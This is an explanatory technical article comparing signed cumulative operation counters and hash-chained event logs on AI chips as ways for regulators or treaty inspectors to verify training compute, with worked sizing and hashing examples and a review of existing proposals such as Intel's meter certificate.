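# Signed cumulative work counters and itemized event logs for AI chips

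## What the two designs record and what inspectors need to know

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. A big data centre holds tens of thousands of them. Several researchers have proposed that each chip keep a trustworthy record of how many arithmetic steps it performed, when, and for which jobs. Without such a record, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the operator tells them.

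The operator owns or runs the chips and may want to hide some of their use. The inspector, who could be a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner, checks the chips' records to find out how much work they did and what they worked on. Work is measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps counted by the chip. The technical literature usually writes FLOP, for floating-point operation.

A chip could record its work in two ways. It could keep a cumulative counter, a running total that can rise but not fall, and sign the total whenever an inspector reads it. Or it could keep an event log, a series of records that each cover one job or period and are linked so that later changes to any of them can be detected. The counter shows how much work the chip did and takes only a few bytes. The log can also show what the work was, but it takes more storage, reveals more about the operator's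 business to the inspector, and contains more records that the operator could lose.

### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. So a hash works as a fingerprint. An operator who hands over the hash of a file today has fixed the file's content without showing it; if the file comes out next year, the inspector hashes it and compares. Cryptographers call a short value used in this way a commitment. (If outsiders could guess the file, the operator has to mix in some random data first, or they could simply hash their guesses until one matched.)

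A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular private key. The signer uses that key to produce signatures, and anyone can check them with a matching public key, which can't be used to make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work on a chip. The chip generates its own pair of keys, ideally in a dedicated security module. The public key is shared before any measuring starts, and the chip keeps the private key inside and uses it to sign the measurements. An inspector who checks the signature then knows that this chip produced this number and that nobody altered it on the way.

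A signed number can still be wrong. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a security module that receives corrupted input will produce untrustworthy output even when its own processing is flawless. An attacker who copies the private key can also sign any number.

A signature also doesn't show when the chip made it, so an operator could save Monday's signed total and present it again on Friday to hide four days of work. To prevent this, the inspector sends a nonce, a fresh random number, with each request. The chip returns a signed reading that combines the nonce, the counter's value and the chip's identity under one signature. Monday's reading would fail on Friday because it contains Monday's nonce.

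The total has to be stored in a monotonic counter, which can only increase. The counter must keep its value when the chip is off, or the operator could reset it by cutting the power. O'Gara and colleagues include the total number of operations a chip has ever performed among the values such a counter should hold, though a number that changes so fast takes some care to store.

The event log uses a hash chain, in which each record's hash covers both the record and the hash before it. If someone edits the fifth record, its hash changes, which changes the sixth hash, and so on to the end. An inspector who kept the latest hash, called the chain head, from a previous visit can therefore detect any edit to the records that existed then.

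### One chip, one day

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second that averages 40% of that peak performs 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 = 3.456 × 10^19 operations a day. If its counter started at zero and the chip has run at this pace for 30 days, an inspector who reads the counter at midnight gets a signed value of 1.03680 × 10^21. At the next midnight, the signed value is 1.07136 × 10^21. Subtracting the first reading from the second gives the inspector one number, the total operations performed that day.

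The event log for the same day might hold four records. The jobs and hashes below are invented, and a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.

| Record | Interval | Job | Operations | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00:00–14:00 | Training model A | 2.268 × 10^19 | 7d10 | 9c41 |
| 2 | 14:00–15:00 | Idle | 0 | 9c41 | e07b |
| 3 | 15:00–20:00 | Serving users of model B | 0.540 × 10^19 | e07b | 35fa |
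| 4 | 20:00–24:00 | Training model A | 0.648 × 10^19 | 35fa | b2c8 |

The operations add up to the same 3.456 × 10^19, but the inspector can now see that 84% of them went into training model A and that the chip was idle for an hour after lunch. The chain head is b2c8, and the next day's first record will link to it.

Some columns are more trustworthy than others. A meter on the chip can count operations, but the job's name normally comes from software that the operator controls, so "training model A" is the operator's claim. The hash chain stops the operator from changing that claim afterwards but doesn't show whether it was true when recorded. A chip or a network switch might instead infer the kind of job from its pattern, such as steady throughput near the peak or the way chips exchange data. O'Gara and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, called workload classification. An operator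 can obscure the pattern by adding irrelevant computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud settings, but that nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion.

### Who would ask for such a record

The European Union already has a rule based on a count of operations. *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, lists the extra duties for developers of such models: notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious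 incidents and securing the model against attack.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* includes supplying incorrect or misleading information among the grounds for a fine. An honest developer therefore has some reason to want a figure it can prove.

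Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own reports of training compute, and that none yet has an independent technical means of checking them. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines accept estimates based on either the use of the hardware or the design of the model. Erben and colleagues give formulas for both. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of the peak that the chips achieve. The design estimate is six times the number of active model parameters times the number of training examples (for a language model, tokens of text).

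A regulator can ask for both estimates and compare them, but the comparison only catches large discrepancies. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. A developer who used 3 × 10^25 operations could report 9 × 10^24, which is below the legal threshold. The report would be too low by a factor of about 3.3, which is too small a gap to count as evidence of a breach even if the other estimate were honest. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing documents cannot detect fraud, because direct verification needs access to the hardware. They also distinguish between reporting too small a number for a known run and not reporting the run at all.

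Treaty partners would ask for more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how countries could check each other's promises, such as a promise not to conduct training runs above an agreed size. It assumes that the cheat may be a state with ample resources. In one of its methods, compute accounting, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the other side verify the entries, and then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The registry resembles an event log, and calculating the unexplained chip-hours requires a trustworthy total. The proposals that Ansari surveys go further, up to a "Global Compute Pause Button" with hard caps on operations, but all of them are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

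### A limit on one training run and a limit on a site

Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 90 days (7.776 × 10^6 seconds) at 40% of their peak speed, which is 10^15 operations a second per chip. Each chip performs 0.4 × 10^15 × 7.776 × 10^6 operations, or about 3.1 × 10^21, and the site performs about 3.1 × 10^25. The examples for both designs use these numbers.

The example site's figures are realistic, if modest. Erben and colleagues estimate that an H100 peaks at close to 10^15 16-bit operations per second, that chips typically run at 20% to 60% of peak, and that leading training runs last two to four months. Their simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,384 H100s. That is a little more than the example site performs in its 90 days. One site had passed 100,000 chips by July 2024.

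The site's total is three times the EU threshold, but the threshold applies to individual models, so the total does not settle whether anyone broke a rule. If all the chips trained one model, that model crossed 10^25 operations on the 29th day. If they trained 31 models of equal size, each took about 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. If they spent the quarter answering users' questions, they may have trained nothing. The counters would show the same readings in all three cases.

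A low total is more informative. If the site had performed only 8 × 10^24 operations, no run confined to that site and those 90 days could have crossed the threshold. But a run can be spread over several sites. If the 10,000 chips were divided equally among four sites, each site's total would be 7.8 × 10^24, below the threshold, while a training run across all four would total 3.1 × 10^25. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that, under a treaty, inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

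Sources also disagree about which operations count toward a model's total. PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that another model writes). Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data, though they note that a recital of the Act supports including it. They also note that hardware measurements can't show afterwards which operations were used for which technique. Inspectors could apply either definition to a log with truthful labels, but they couldn't break down a counter's single total.

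For some rules, inspectors need only the total. A treaty could cap the number of operations a site may perform in a quarter. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that expires after a set amount of computational work, after which the chip's owner must obtain a new one. Neither rule depends on what the chips were computing, so a counter is enough, and a log would reveal a good deal of information unnecessarily. Whoever specifies the record should first decide which kind of rule it has to serve.

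### What exists in 2026

Neither design is available on current chips. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026) that current commercial GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) have no tamper-evident way to monitor their use. The H100 has no sealed logging. It has performance counters, which engineers use to find bottlenecks, but anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them.

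Ansari, writing in April 2026, rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four grades, which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Adapting the existing performance counters would be the cheapest option and, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest against a determined adversary. A separate guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would be stronger, but nobody has published how much it would reduce speed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carry them. A programme begun in mid-2026 would reach wide coverage between the end of 2031 and 2034.

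Event logging is no more developed than work counters. Erben and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal for chips that log their own activity for inspectors and conclude that the technology it requires is not yet available.

The individual parts, namely monotonic counters, protected memory and signing modules, already exist in other devices. O'Gara and colleagues caution that engineers designed them to resist different attackers, and that much hardware security research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and its owner may have unsupervised physical access to it for years. The evidence for and against the two designs therefore comes from proposals, measurements on other kinds of systems, and arithmetic.

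In the meantime, inspectors can use cloud companies' billing records, which Ansari rates as deployable now. Those records don't cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

### Four tests

Storage is the easiest test to quantify. Someone has to keep every record, but the scarcer resource is the chip's protected state, the few bytes that the operator must not be able to change. A counter needs little storage beyond those bytes, while a log grows for as long as the chip runs. At four records per chip per day, the example site would write 3.6 million records in 90 days.

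An operator with something to hide would start by deleting records. Removing the newest records from a hash chain, an attack known as truncation, leaves a shorter chain that is still internally valid. Rollback, which restores the chip's stored state to an earlier value, threatens counters as well as logs. An operator could also leave some chips out of the inspection. The test is which of these an inspector would notice, and how soon.

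The two designs differ in how much they disclose beyond what auditors need to know. A counter's total for a day reveals little, but a log listing each job's time and size could show a competitor how a company trains its models. O'Gara and colleagues worry that even the fear of such leaks could push developers to race harder.

An inspector who arrives late needs to reconstruct what the chips did earlier. Suppose that on day 90 of the example, the inspector suspects that the site trained an undeclared model between days 20 and 60. At 40% of peak, the chips would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in those forty days, enough to cross the EU threshold. Two counter readings, from the first day and the last, would confirm only that the chips had been busy. A complete log could show which jobs ran in those weeks, provided that its labels were accurate when the chips wrote them.

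## Building a counter that only rises and signs its readings

The designer of a cumulative counter must first choose what quantity to count. That choice determines how many bits the total needs and how easily the operator can distort it. The designer then has to decide how to preserve the total when the power fails, how the chip responds to an inspector's request, and how the inspector checks the response.

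### Operations, cycles, time or energy

Operations are the obvious thing to count because rules about AI training refer to them, but they are harder to measure than clock cycles, powered-on time or energy. A chip performs operations in many arithmetic units at once, and the meter has to gather all those counts somewhere the operator can't reach. Each of the other three measures can stand in for operations with some loss of accuracy. The table compares all four for the example chip, which peaks at 10^15 operations a second, assuming a clock rate of 2 × 10^9 cycles a second and a power draw of 700 watts.

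| Quantity | What raises the total | Main weakness | Bits for five years at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Each arithmetic step | Different number formats need a common rule | 78 |
| Clock cycles | Each tick of the chip's clock | Cycles spent waiting count as much as cycles spent working | 59 |
| Powered-on time, in seconds | Each second with the power on | An idle chip counts as much as a busy one | 28 |
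| Energy, in millijoules | Electricity drawn | The energy cost of an operation varies | 47 |

Converting chip time into operations requires knowing utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's computation twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Providers would use the hardware estimate described earlier, which depends on utilisation. A meter that records only time doesn't measure utilisation, so the figure would have to come from the provider's or the operator's own records. At full utilisation, the example site would perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations. At the usual 20% to 60%, it would perform between 1.6 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25. An inspector could assume 100% and treat the result as a ceiling, but an honest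 operator running at 40% would then have to account for 2.5 times the work its chips did.

Clock cycles track work a little better, because a chip that slows its clock to save power also counts fewer cycles. But at the assumed clock speed, the example chip can perform up to 500,000 operations per cycle, or none if its arithmetic units are waiting for data. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) still chose cycles for a scheme that switches off unlicensed chips. All AI chips can count cycles, and a chip probably has several clocks that it could compare to detect tampering. Cycles make sense for an off-switch, which doesn't need a precise measure of work, but they are less suitable for an inspector checking whether a site passed 10^25 operations.

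Energy is a practical quantity to count because the inspector can measure it with their own meter outside the chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that this meter is perfectly trustworthy and examines what the operator can still hide. The operator controls the number formats, the values being multiplied, the clocks and the idle states, so the inspector can't tell how much energy each operation uses or how much power the machine draws for other purposes. Suppose the operator declares work at the usual energy per operation but uses 20% less. The electricity declared for 100 operations would then be enough for 125, so the operator could run 25 undeclared operations.

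### Number formats

A count of operations avoids these conversions but requires a definition of an operation. AI chips work with numbers of different lengths, such as 32, 16 or 8 bits, and can usually process shorter, less precise numbers faster. A model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 operations on 8-bit numbers is over the EU threshold of 10^25 if every operation counts as one. If the rule instead weights operations by length, counting a 16-bit operation as one and an 8-bit operation as half, the total is 8 × 10^24 and the model is under the threshold.

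Matrix arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. A meter could count each multiply-and-add as one event, whereas the usual formulas for training compute count it as two operations, so this factor of two also has to be settled.

Integer arithmetic opens a larger gap. If the meter covered only the floating-point units, an operator could keep some work out of the total by doing it in integers. O'Gara and colleagues list floating-point units as the part of a chip to meter for high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and integer units for high-speed matrix multiplication.

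The most flexible solution is to keep a separate raw total for each format and let whoever enforces the rule apply any weights later. Inspectors could then recompute old readings if lawmakers changed the weights. Each extra total takes about ten bytes of protected state and shows the inspector which formats the developer uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go further and let its verification body restrict the numerical precision of chips, to distinguish AI from other work. Permitting fewer formats would also make operations easier to count, but it would be a much more drastic intervention than adding a register.

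### Performance counters and secure meters

The performance counters already on AI chips record floating-point operations, memory accesses and data sent between chips, but the operator can reset them. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption* documents a function that returns a GPU's total energy use in millijoules "since the driver was last reloaded". The driver is software on the operator's own computer, so the operator can reset the total by reloading it.

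O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters, which would count similar things but keep the values outside the user's control. Only an approved event, such as a licence renewal, could reset them. The meter would also need a protected connection to the component that signs its readings. O'Gara and colleagues list both preventing resets and transmitting readings securely as open research problems.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests getting the count by reading performance counters, scanning the programs that the chip executes, or estimating it from power use. The power estimate would bring back the energy problem. The paper's design places a separate processor beside the AI chip inside a protected enclosure. Ansari notes that one enclosure is easier to harden than a whole chip but creates a single point of failure.

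In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) takes the opposite approach and proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own usage meter. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's transistors. To use the chip without authorisation, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ansari objects that no single tamper-proof boundary protects the blocks.

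### Sizing the register

The running total sits in a register, a small store with a fixed number of bits. Computers commonly use 64 bits, which can hold a value of up to 1.8 × 10^19. If the register counts single operations, a chip running at its peak of 10^15 operations a second fills it in about 5.1 hours, and the count then returns to zero. At 40% of peak, this would happen once or twice between daily readings, and the inspector couldn't tell which.

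In five years at peak speed, the chip would perform 1.58 × 10^23 operations. A 77-bit register can count only to 1.51 × 10^23, so the counter needs 78 bits. Memory comes in eight-bit bytes, so the counter would take up ten bytes, or 80 bits, which would last this chip 38 years at peak speed. A chip ten times as fast would need 81 bits to last five years.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets aside 12 bytes for the count of operations on each chip and calls that more than enough. At 10^15 operations a second, 12 bytes would last about 2.5 million years. The count resets each time the chip powers on, so it needs less room than a lifetime total would. But 12 bytes is a sensible size for a lifetime counter too, because the two spare bytes take up almost no space.

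Counting in larger units saves space. In units of 10^12 operations, the total for five years at peak speed needs only 38 bits, which fit in five bytes. A fast circuit counts single operations and adds one to the stored total whenever it reaches 10^12. If the power fails before then, the chip loses count of at most a millisecond of work at peak speed.

### Keeping the total when the power fails

The fast memory inside a chip, SRAM, loses its contents without power. Flash memory keeps them, but writing to it is slow and gradually wears it out, so a chip can't save every increment of a number that rises 10^15 times a second. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the live total in SRAM and copying it to flash at regular intervals, such as once an hour, which amounts to about 43,800 writes in five years. A capacitor, which stores a little electricity, would power one last copy when the supply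 fails.

The operator controls the power supply and can cut it at the worst moment. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a badly timed cut could leave the stored value improperly updated. A standard precaution is to keep two copies and always overwrite the older one, so that a complete copy survives. The chip also needs a rule for when the capacitor fails or the operator has removed it. If the chip resumed from the last hourly copy, the operator could cut the power 59 minutes after each copy and hide nearly all of the chip's work.

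Rounding up at boot closes that gap. When the chip starts, it takes the last saved total and adds the most work it could have done since that save. If the total is saved hourly, that is one hour at peak speed, or 3,600 × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^18 operations. The counter may then be too high but can't be too low. O'Gara and colleagues consider rounding unsuitable for an exact count of something that rises this fast, but a rule with a threshold of 10^25 doesn't require an exact count. The example chip performs 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so one restart adds about 0.12% to its total.

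The error grows with the number of restarts. A chip that restarts every day for 90 days can overcount by up to 3.24 × 10^20 operations, or about 10% of its real total. Across the 10,000 chips at the example site, the error could reach 3.24 × 10^24 operations, nearly a third of the EU threshold. An operator could do undeclared work in the last hour before each restart and then attribute it to rounding. The chip should therefore also count its restarts, so the inspector knows how much of the total could be error. Copying the count to flash every six minutes would cut the error to a tenth but would require ten times as many writes.

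O'Gara and colleagues also describe a counter made of fuses, which the chip burns one at a time and nobody can restore. They think it practical only for counting small numbers of rare events, such as licence activations. It might also be practical for a coarse work count. If the chip burned one fuse for every 10^20 operations, five years at peak speed would use about 1,580 fuses. If an attacker restored old flash contents, the fuses would still limit the loss from the count to less than 28 hours of work at peak speed.

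A new chip could have room for that many, since one block design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses about 2,000 antifuses, which are one-way switches that close when programmed. According to the same paper, programming them requires a high-voltage source outside the block, which an attacker might disable. Existing chips have much less room. Petrie guessed in 2024 that tens or hundreds of fuse bits might be free.

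### What the signed reading contains

No standard format exists for a signed reading of an AI chip's work, so the layout below is an illustration. It uses the signature method of Intel's server processors, whose meter is the nearest commercial example.

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 2 | Fixes the order and meaning of the fields |
| Chip identity | 16 | Ties the reading to one chip |
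| Nonce | 16 | Ties the reading to one request |
| Quantity and unit | 2 | For example, single 16-bit operations |
| Counter value | 12 | The total since manufacture |
| Restart count | 4 | Shows how much of the total may be rounding |
| Firmware hash | 48 | Identifies the chip's internal software |
| Status flags | 2 | Record failed self-checks or signs of tampering |
| Signature | 96 | Covers all the fields above |

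That makes 198 bytes, or about 2 MB for one reading from each of the site's 10,000 chips. Each separate total for another number format would add 12 bytes.

The inspector sends a separate nonce for each chip, and the chip copies its live total when the nonce arrives. The operator's software can carry the messages in both directions, because any change to the reading would invalidate the signature. At a site with no internet connection, someone can carry the messages on a disk. Sixteen random bytes are ample for the nonce. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie calculates that a new nonce of that length has about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones.

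The inspector then checks the reading:

1. The chip's identity is on the list of chips at the site, and the signature verifies with the public key registered for that chip.
2. The nonce is the one the inspector just sent to that chip.
3. The firmware hash belongs to an approved version, and no status flag reports a fault.
4. The quantity and unit match the previous reading.
5. The counter and the restart count are at least as high as last time.
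6. The counter has risen by no more than the chip could have performed, plus the permitted rounding for each restart.

In the one-day example, the counter rose by 3.456 × 10^19 operations. The chip can perform at most 86,400 × 10^15 = 8.64 × 10^19 in a day, so the rise is plausible. If the chip had restarted twice that day, up to 7.2 × 10^18 of the rise could be rounding, and the inspector could be sure of only 2.7 × 10^19 operations.

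These checks catch a total that is too high more easily than one that is too low. If the operator disconnects a chip's meter, the chip could return the same small number, with a valid signature, as a chip that sat idle all day. Petrie (2024) expects attacks on the meter's signal wires and considers them difficult to prevent in general. Petrie suggests comparing several meters on the chip and penalising any mismatch, for example with the loss of the chip's remaining licence. For a counter, the penalty could be a permanent flag that appears in every later reading.

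### Intel's meter certificate

Intel has built a related commercial meter for server processors. Intel On Demand, originally called Software Defined Silicon, let customers buy certain Xeon processors with some features switched off and activate those features later with a licence. The features included accelerators for compressing, moving and analysing data. Customers could pay once for permanent use or pay according to use, and paying by use required a meter that both sides could accept.

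Intel (2022) published the layout of the resulting record, the meter certificate. It opens with a four-byte label, a version number and the processor's eight-byte identity. The next field gives the counters' tick length in milliseconds, normally 1,000. A master reference counter follows; it always rises and measures how long the processor has been powered up. The certificate then lists the licensed features, with a four-byte code and a four-byte counter for each.

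Suppose that between two certificates the reference counter rises by 2,592,000 one-second ticks (30 days) and a feature's counter rises by 648,000. The feature then accounts for a quarter of the powered-on time. The reference counter also puts certificates in order without a calendar clock.

Four bytes are enough for all these counters because they measure time. A four-byte counter that goes up once per second takes 136 years to overflow. If it counted single operations on the example AI chip, it would overflow in about four millionths of a second.

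The certificate is unsigned. Linux machines can read it as an ordinary file, using a change that Box (2022) submitted for Intel in *platform/x86/intel/sdsi*. The reader verifies the certificate with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets one piece of hardware authenticate another. After a reset, the two sides first agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The reader can then fetch the certificate chain for the processor's key, challenge the processor to prove that it holds the private key, and request a signed hash of the memory region that stores the meter certificate. If this hash matches the hash of the certificate that the reader received, the counters are genuine. Intel's version uses SHA-384 for the hashes and a 384-bit elliptic-curve signature.

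A newly signed reading can still be out of date, because the certificate is updated only every eight hours, according to an April 2024 change to the Linux kernel. The same change added a second file with current values, which it describes as "untested", apparently meaning that the processor doesn't certify them. One possible reason for the slow schedule is that the processor's permanent memory permits a limited number of updates. According to the documentation, the processor sets warning flags when 50%, 75% and 90% of them have been used.

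An eight-hour delay hardly matters for a monthly bill, but on the example AI site it would leave about 1.2 × 10^23 operations out of a reading. An AI chip should sign its live total, or at least include the value's age in the signed reading.

Intel has since dropped the project. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the public code repository on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support it. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the current Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* attributes the failure to pricing. The accelerators were already inside the processors that customers had bought, so a further fee looked like paying twice. TechRadar reports that cloud companies refused to pay the fee.

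Intel explained little in public, so these reasons are outsiders' inferences. None of the reports lists the meter as a cause. But the meter's short time on the market is weak evidence about its security, because Intel's customers had far less to gain from cheating than a state hiding a training run would.

### Counting down an allowance

Under offline licensing, the meter counts down instead of up. A regulator issues each chip a licence for a set amount of work, the chip's meter deducts work as it is done, and the chip stops computing when the allowance reaches zero. The owner needs no live connection to the regulator, because a licence is a small signed file that can be sent by email or on a disk.

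A licence in Petrie's 2024 design contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles. At 2 × 10^9 cycles a second, that allowance lasts 5.8 days. The chip accepts the licence only if the regulator's signature verifies, the identity matches its own and the licence number is higher than any it has used. It then records the number permanently and adds the allowance to its meter.

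The used licence numbers need protected storage, and existing chips have little to spare. If a chip had 100 free fuse bits and burned one for each licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses nonces to avoid this storage. Each security block generates a random nonce and accepts only a licence signed for that nonce, so an old licence no longer works. The block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation.

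Loss of power is much less of a problem here than for a rising counter, which could lose the record of the operator's past work. If a chip loses its remaining allowance, the operator only has to ask for another licence. The meter can therefore sit in ordinary memory and start from zero, with no hourly copies and no capacitor. The drawback for honest operators is that every power cut wastes whatever was left of the current licence.

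Licences limit work without anyone reading a meter. If each licence allows 10^20 operations, a chip in the example needs 32 for its 90 days. A regulator who issues only 20 caps that chip at 2 × 10^21 operations, provided the meter is accurate and the chip has no old licences in reserve. The regulator can also halt a data centre by issuing no new licences, but a lost connection or a destroyed signing key would halt it too. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communication, and several backups of the key.

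Petrie estimated in 2024 that a version in firmware (the chip's internal software) could be deployed on existing chips within a year, though it would remain vulnerable to physical attacks. Two years later, there was still no working prototype of on-chip metering.

The regulator knows from the licences it has issued how much work a chip was allowed to do, but the chip may have done less. An owner could save up licences and use them after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that, before granting more licences, the regulator could require signed evidence from the chip that it has used its earlier ones.

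## Building a hash-chained event log and sizing its storage

The designer of an event log must first decide what counts as an event. Depending on that choice, a chip writes from a few records a day to several hundred million. The choice also determines whether the chip or the operator decides where one record ends and the next begins.

### Four kinds of event

The smallest useful event is a launch, in which the host computer sends the AI chip a small program called a kernel, for example to multiply two matrices or add up a column of numbers. The chip receives the kernel's code and can hash it, so the inspector doesn't have to accept the operator's name for it. But the number of launches depends on how programmers write their software as well as on the amount of work. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) counted launches for small language models on Nvidia's H100 and H200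 chips. In one test, FlashAttention-2, a technique that merges several kernels into one, cut the count for the same input from 903 to 731. A feature called CUDA Graphs lets the host submit a sequence of kernels at once, so a specification based on launches has to state whether the chip records each kernel or each submission.

With a fixed interval, the chip closes a record at regular times by its own clock, such as every minute. The operator can't influence the number of records, and the inspector knows to expect 1,440 a day. The chip also records idle minutes, so a gap is easy to notice. But two jobs may run in the same minute, which would mix their operations in one record. The chip can avoid this by closing a record early whenever the job changes.

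Logging one record per job produces few records and matches how operators and their customers think about the work. But the operator's software decides when a job starts and ends, so an operator could present 90 days of mixed work as one job. Also, if the chip writes a record only when a job finishes, a three-month training run doesn't appear in the log until its last day.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) that developers save during training so they can resume after a fault. Recording each checkpoint's hash would tie the log to a particular model, which would help an inspector who later wants to use saved weights as evidence. But a large model occupies many chips, and software on the host computers assembles the file, so no single chip handles all of it. The operator also chooses when to save, and a chip used only to answer users' questions saves no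 checkpoints.

The flexible-guarantees proposal that set aside 12 bytes for a counter describes, in *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a variant in which the operator does not control the timing. The system takes snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments and keeps their hashes in protected hardware. In an audit, the developer hands over the matching snapshots, together with the code and data that explain how the memory changed between them.

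One-minute intervals are the best default of the four because the expected number of records doesn't depend on the operator's labels or the style of the software. The records can still cover individual launches if the chip updates a running hash with every kernel it receives during the minute and records only the final value. If the operator keeps the list of launches, an inspector can later check it against that value.

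### A 200-byte record

The layout below, like that of the signed reading, is an illustration.

| Field | Bytes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Format version and event type | 4 | Chip |
| Chip identity | 16 | Chip |
| Record number | 8 | Chip |
| Start time and end time | 16 | Chip's clock |
| Operations in the interval | 12 | Chip's meter |
| Data sent to and received from other chips | 16 | Chip's meter |
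| Running hash of the kernels launched | 32 | Chip |
| Job identifier | 16 | Operator's software |
| Hash of the operator's job description | 32 | Operator's software |
| Status flags | 4 | Chip |
| Spare, with room for a counter value | 12 | Chip |
| Hash of the previous record | 32 | Chip |

The job description could name the model, the dataset and the customer. The record stores only a hash of the description, as a commitment. Like any job label, the description is still only the operator's claim.

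Every field has a fixed length so that different records give the hash function different inputs. If lengths could vary, "12" followed by "3" would give it the same input as "1" followed by "23", and two different records could share a hash.

Two hundred bytes is a realistic size for a record. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested their system on server logs that averaged 175 bytes an event. The closest published design for a hardware log, Kalayappan and Sarangi's *SecX*, meters the specialised accelerators inside a processor, such as encryption and compression units, and writes a 578-byte record for each task. Of those, 256 bytes describe the delays the accelerator met when using memory and other resources, and another 256 hold hashes of the task's input and output. If the AI chip's records were that long, all the log sizes below would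 be 2.9 times as large.

### Linking the records

The chip links its records with one rule:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the content of record i (the first 168 bytes in the table), h_(i−1) is the hash of the previous record, the two bars mean joining the two strings end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The chip applies H to all 200 bytes and puts the result, h_i, in the next record. The manufacturer sets the starting value, h_0. If h_0 is a hash of the chip's identity, the operator can't pass off one chip's log as another's.

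SHA-256 is impractical to calculate by hand, so the example below uses a toy hash instead. Each new hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the new record, is divided by 997. Each record is a single number, the operations performed in one hour in units of 10^16. An hour at 40% of the example chip's peak speed is recorded as 144. The chain starts from h_0 = 500.

1. The first record is 144. 31 × 500 + 144 = 15,644, which leaves 689 after division by 997.
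2. The second record is also 144. 31 × 689 + 144 = 21,503, which leaves 566.
3. In the third hour the chip was idle, so the record is 0. 31 × 566 + 0 = 17,546, which leaves 597.
4. In the fourth hour the chip worked for half the time, so the record is 72. 31 × 597 + 72 = 18,579, which leaves 633.

The chain head is 633. Now the operator changes record 2 from 144 to 0 to hide an hour of work.

| Record | Original value | Original hash | Edited value | New hash |
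|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 689 | 144 | 689 |
| 2 | 144 | 566 | 0 | 422 |
| 3 | 0 | 597 | 0 | 121 |
| 4 | 72 | 633 | 72 | 832 |

Records 3 and 4 haven't changed, but their hashes have. If the operator leaves the old hashes in place, an inspector who recalculates them finds a mismatch at record 2. If the operator replaces them all, the chain is consistent again but ends in 832, while the chip still holds 633.

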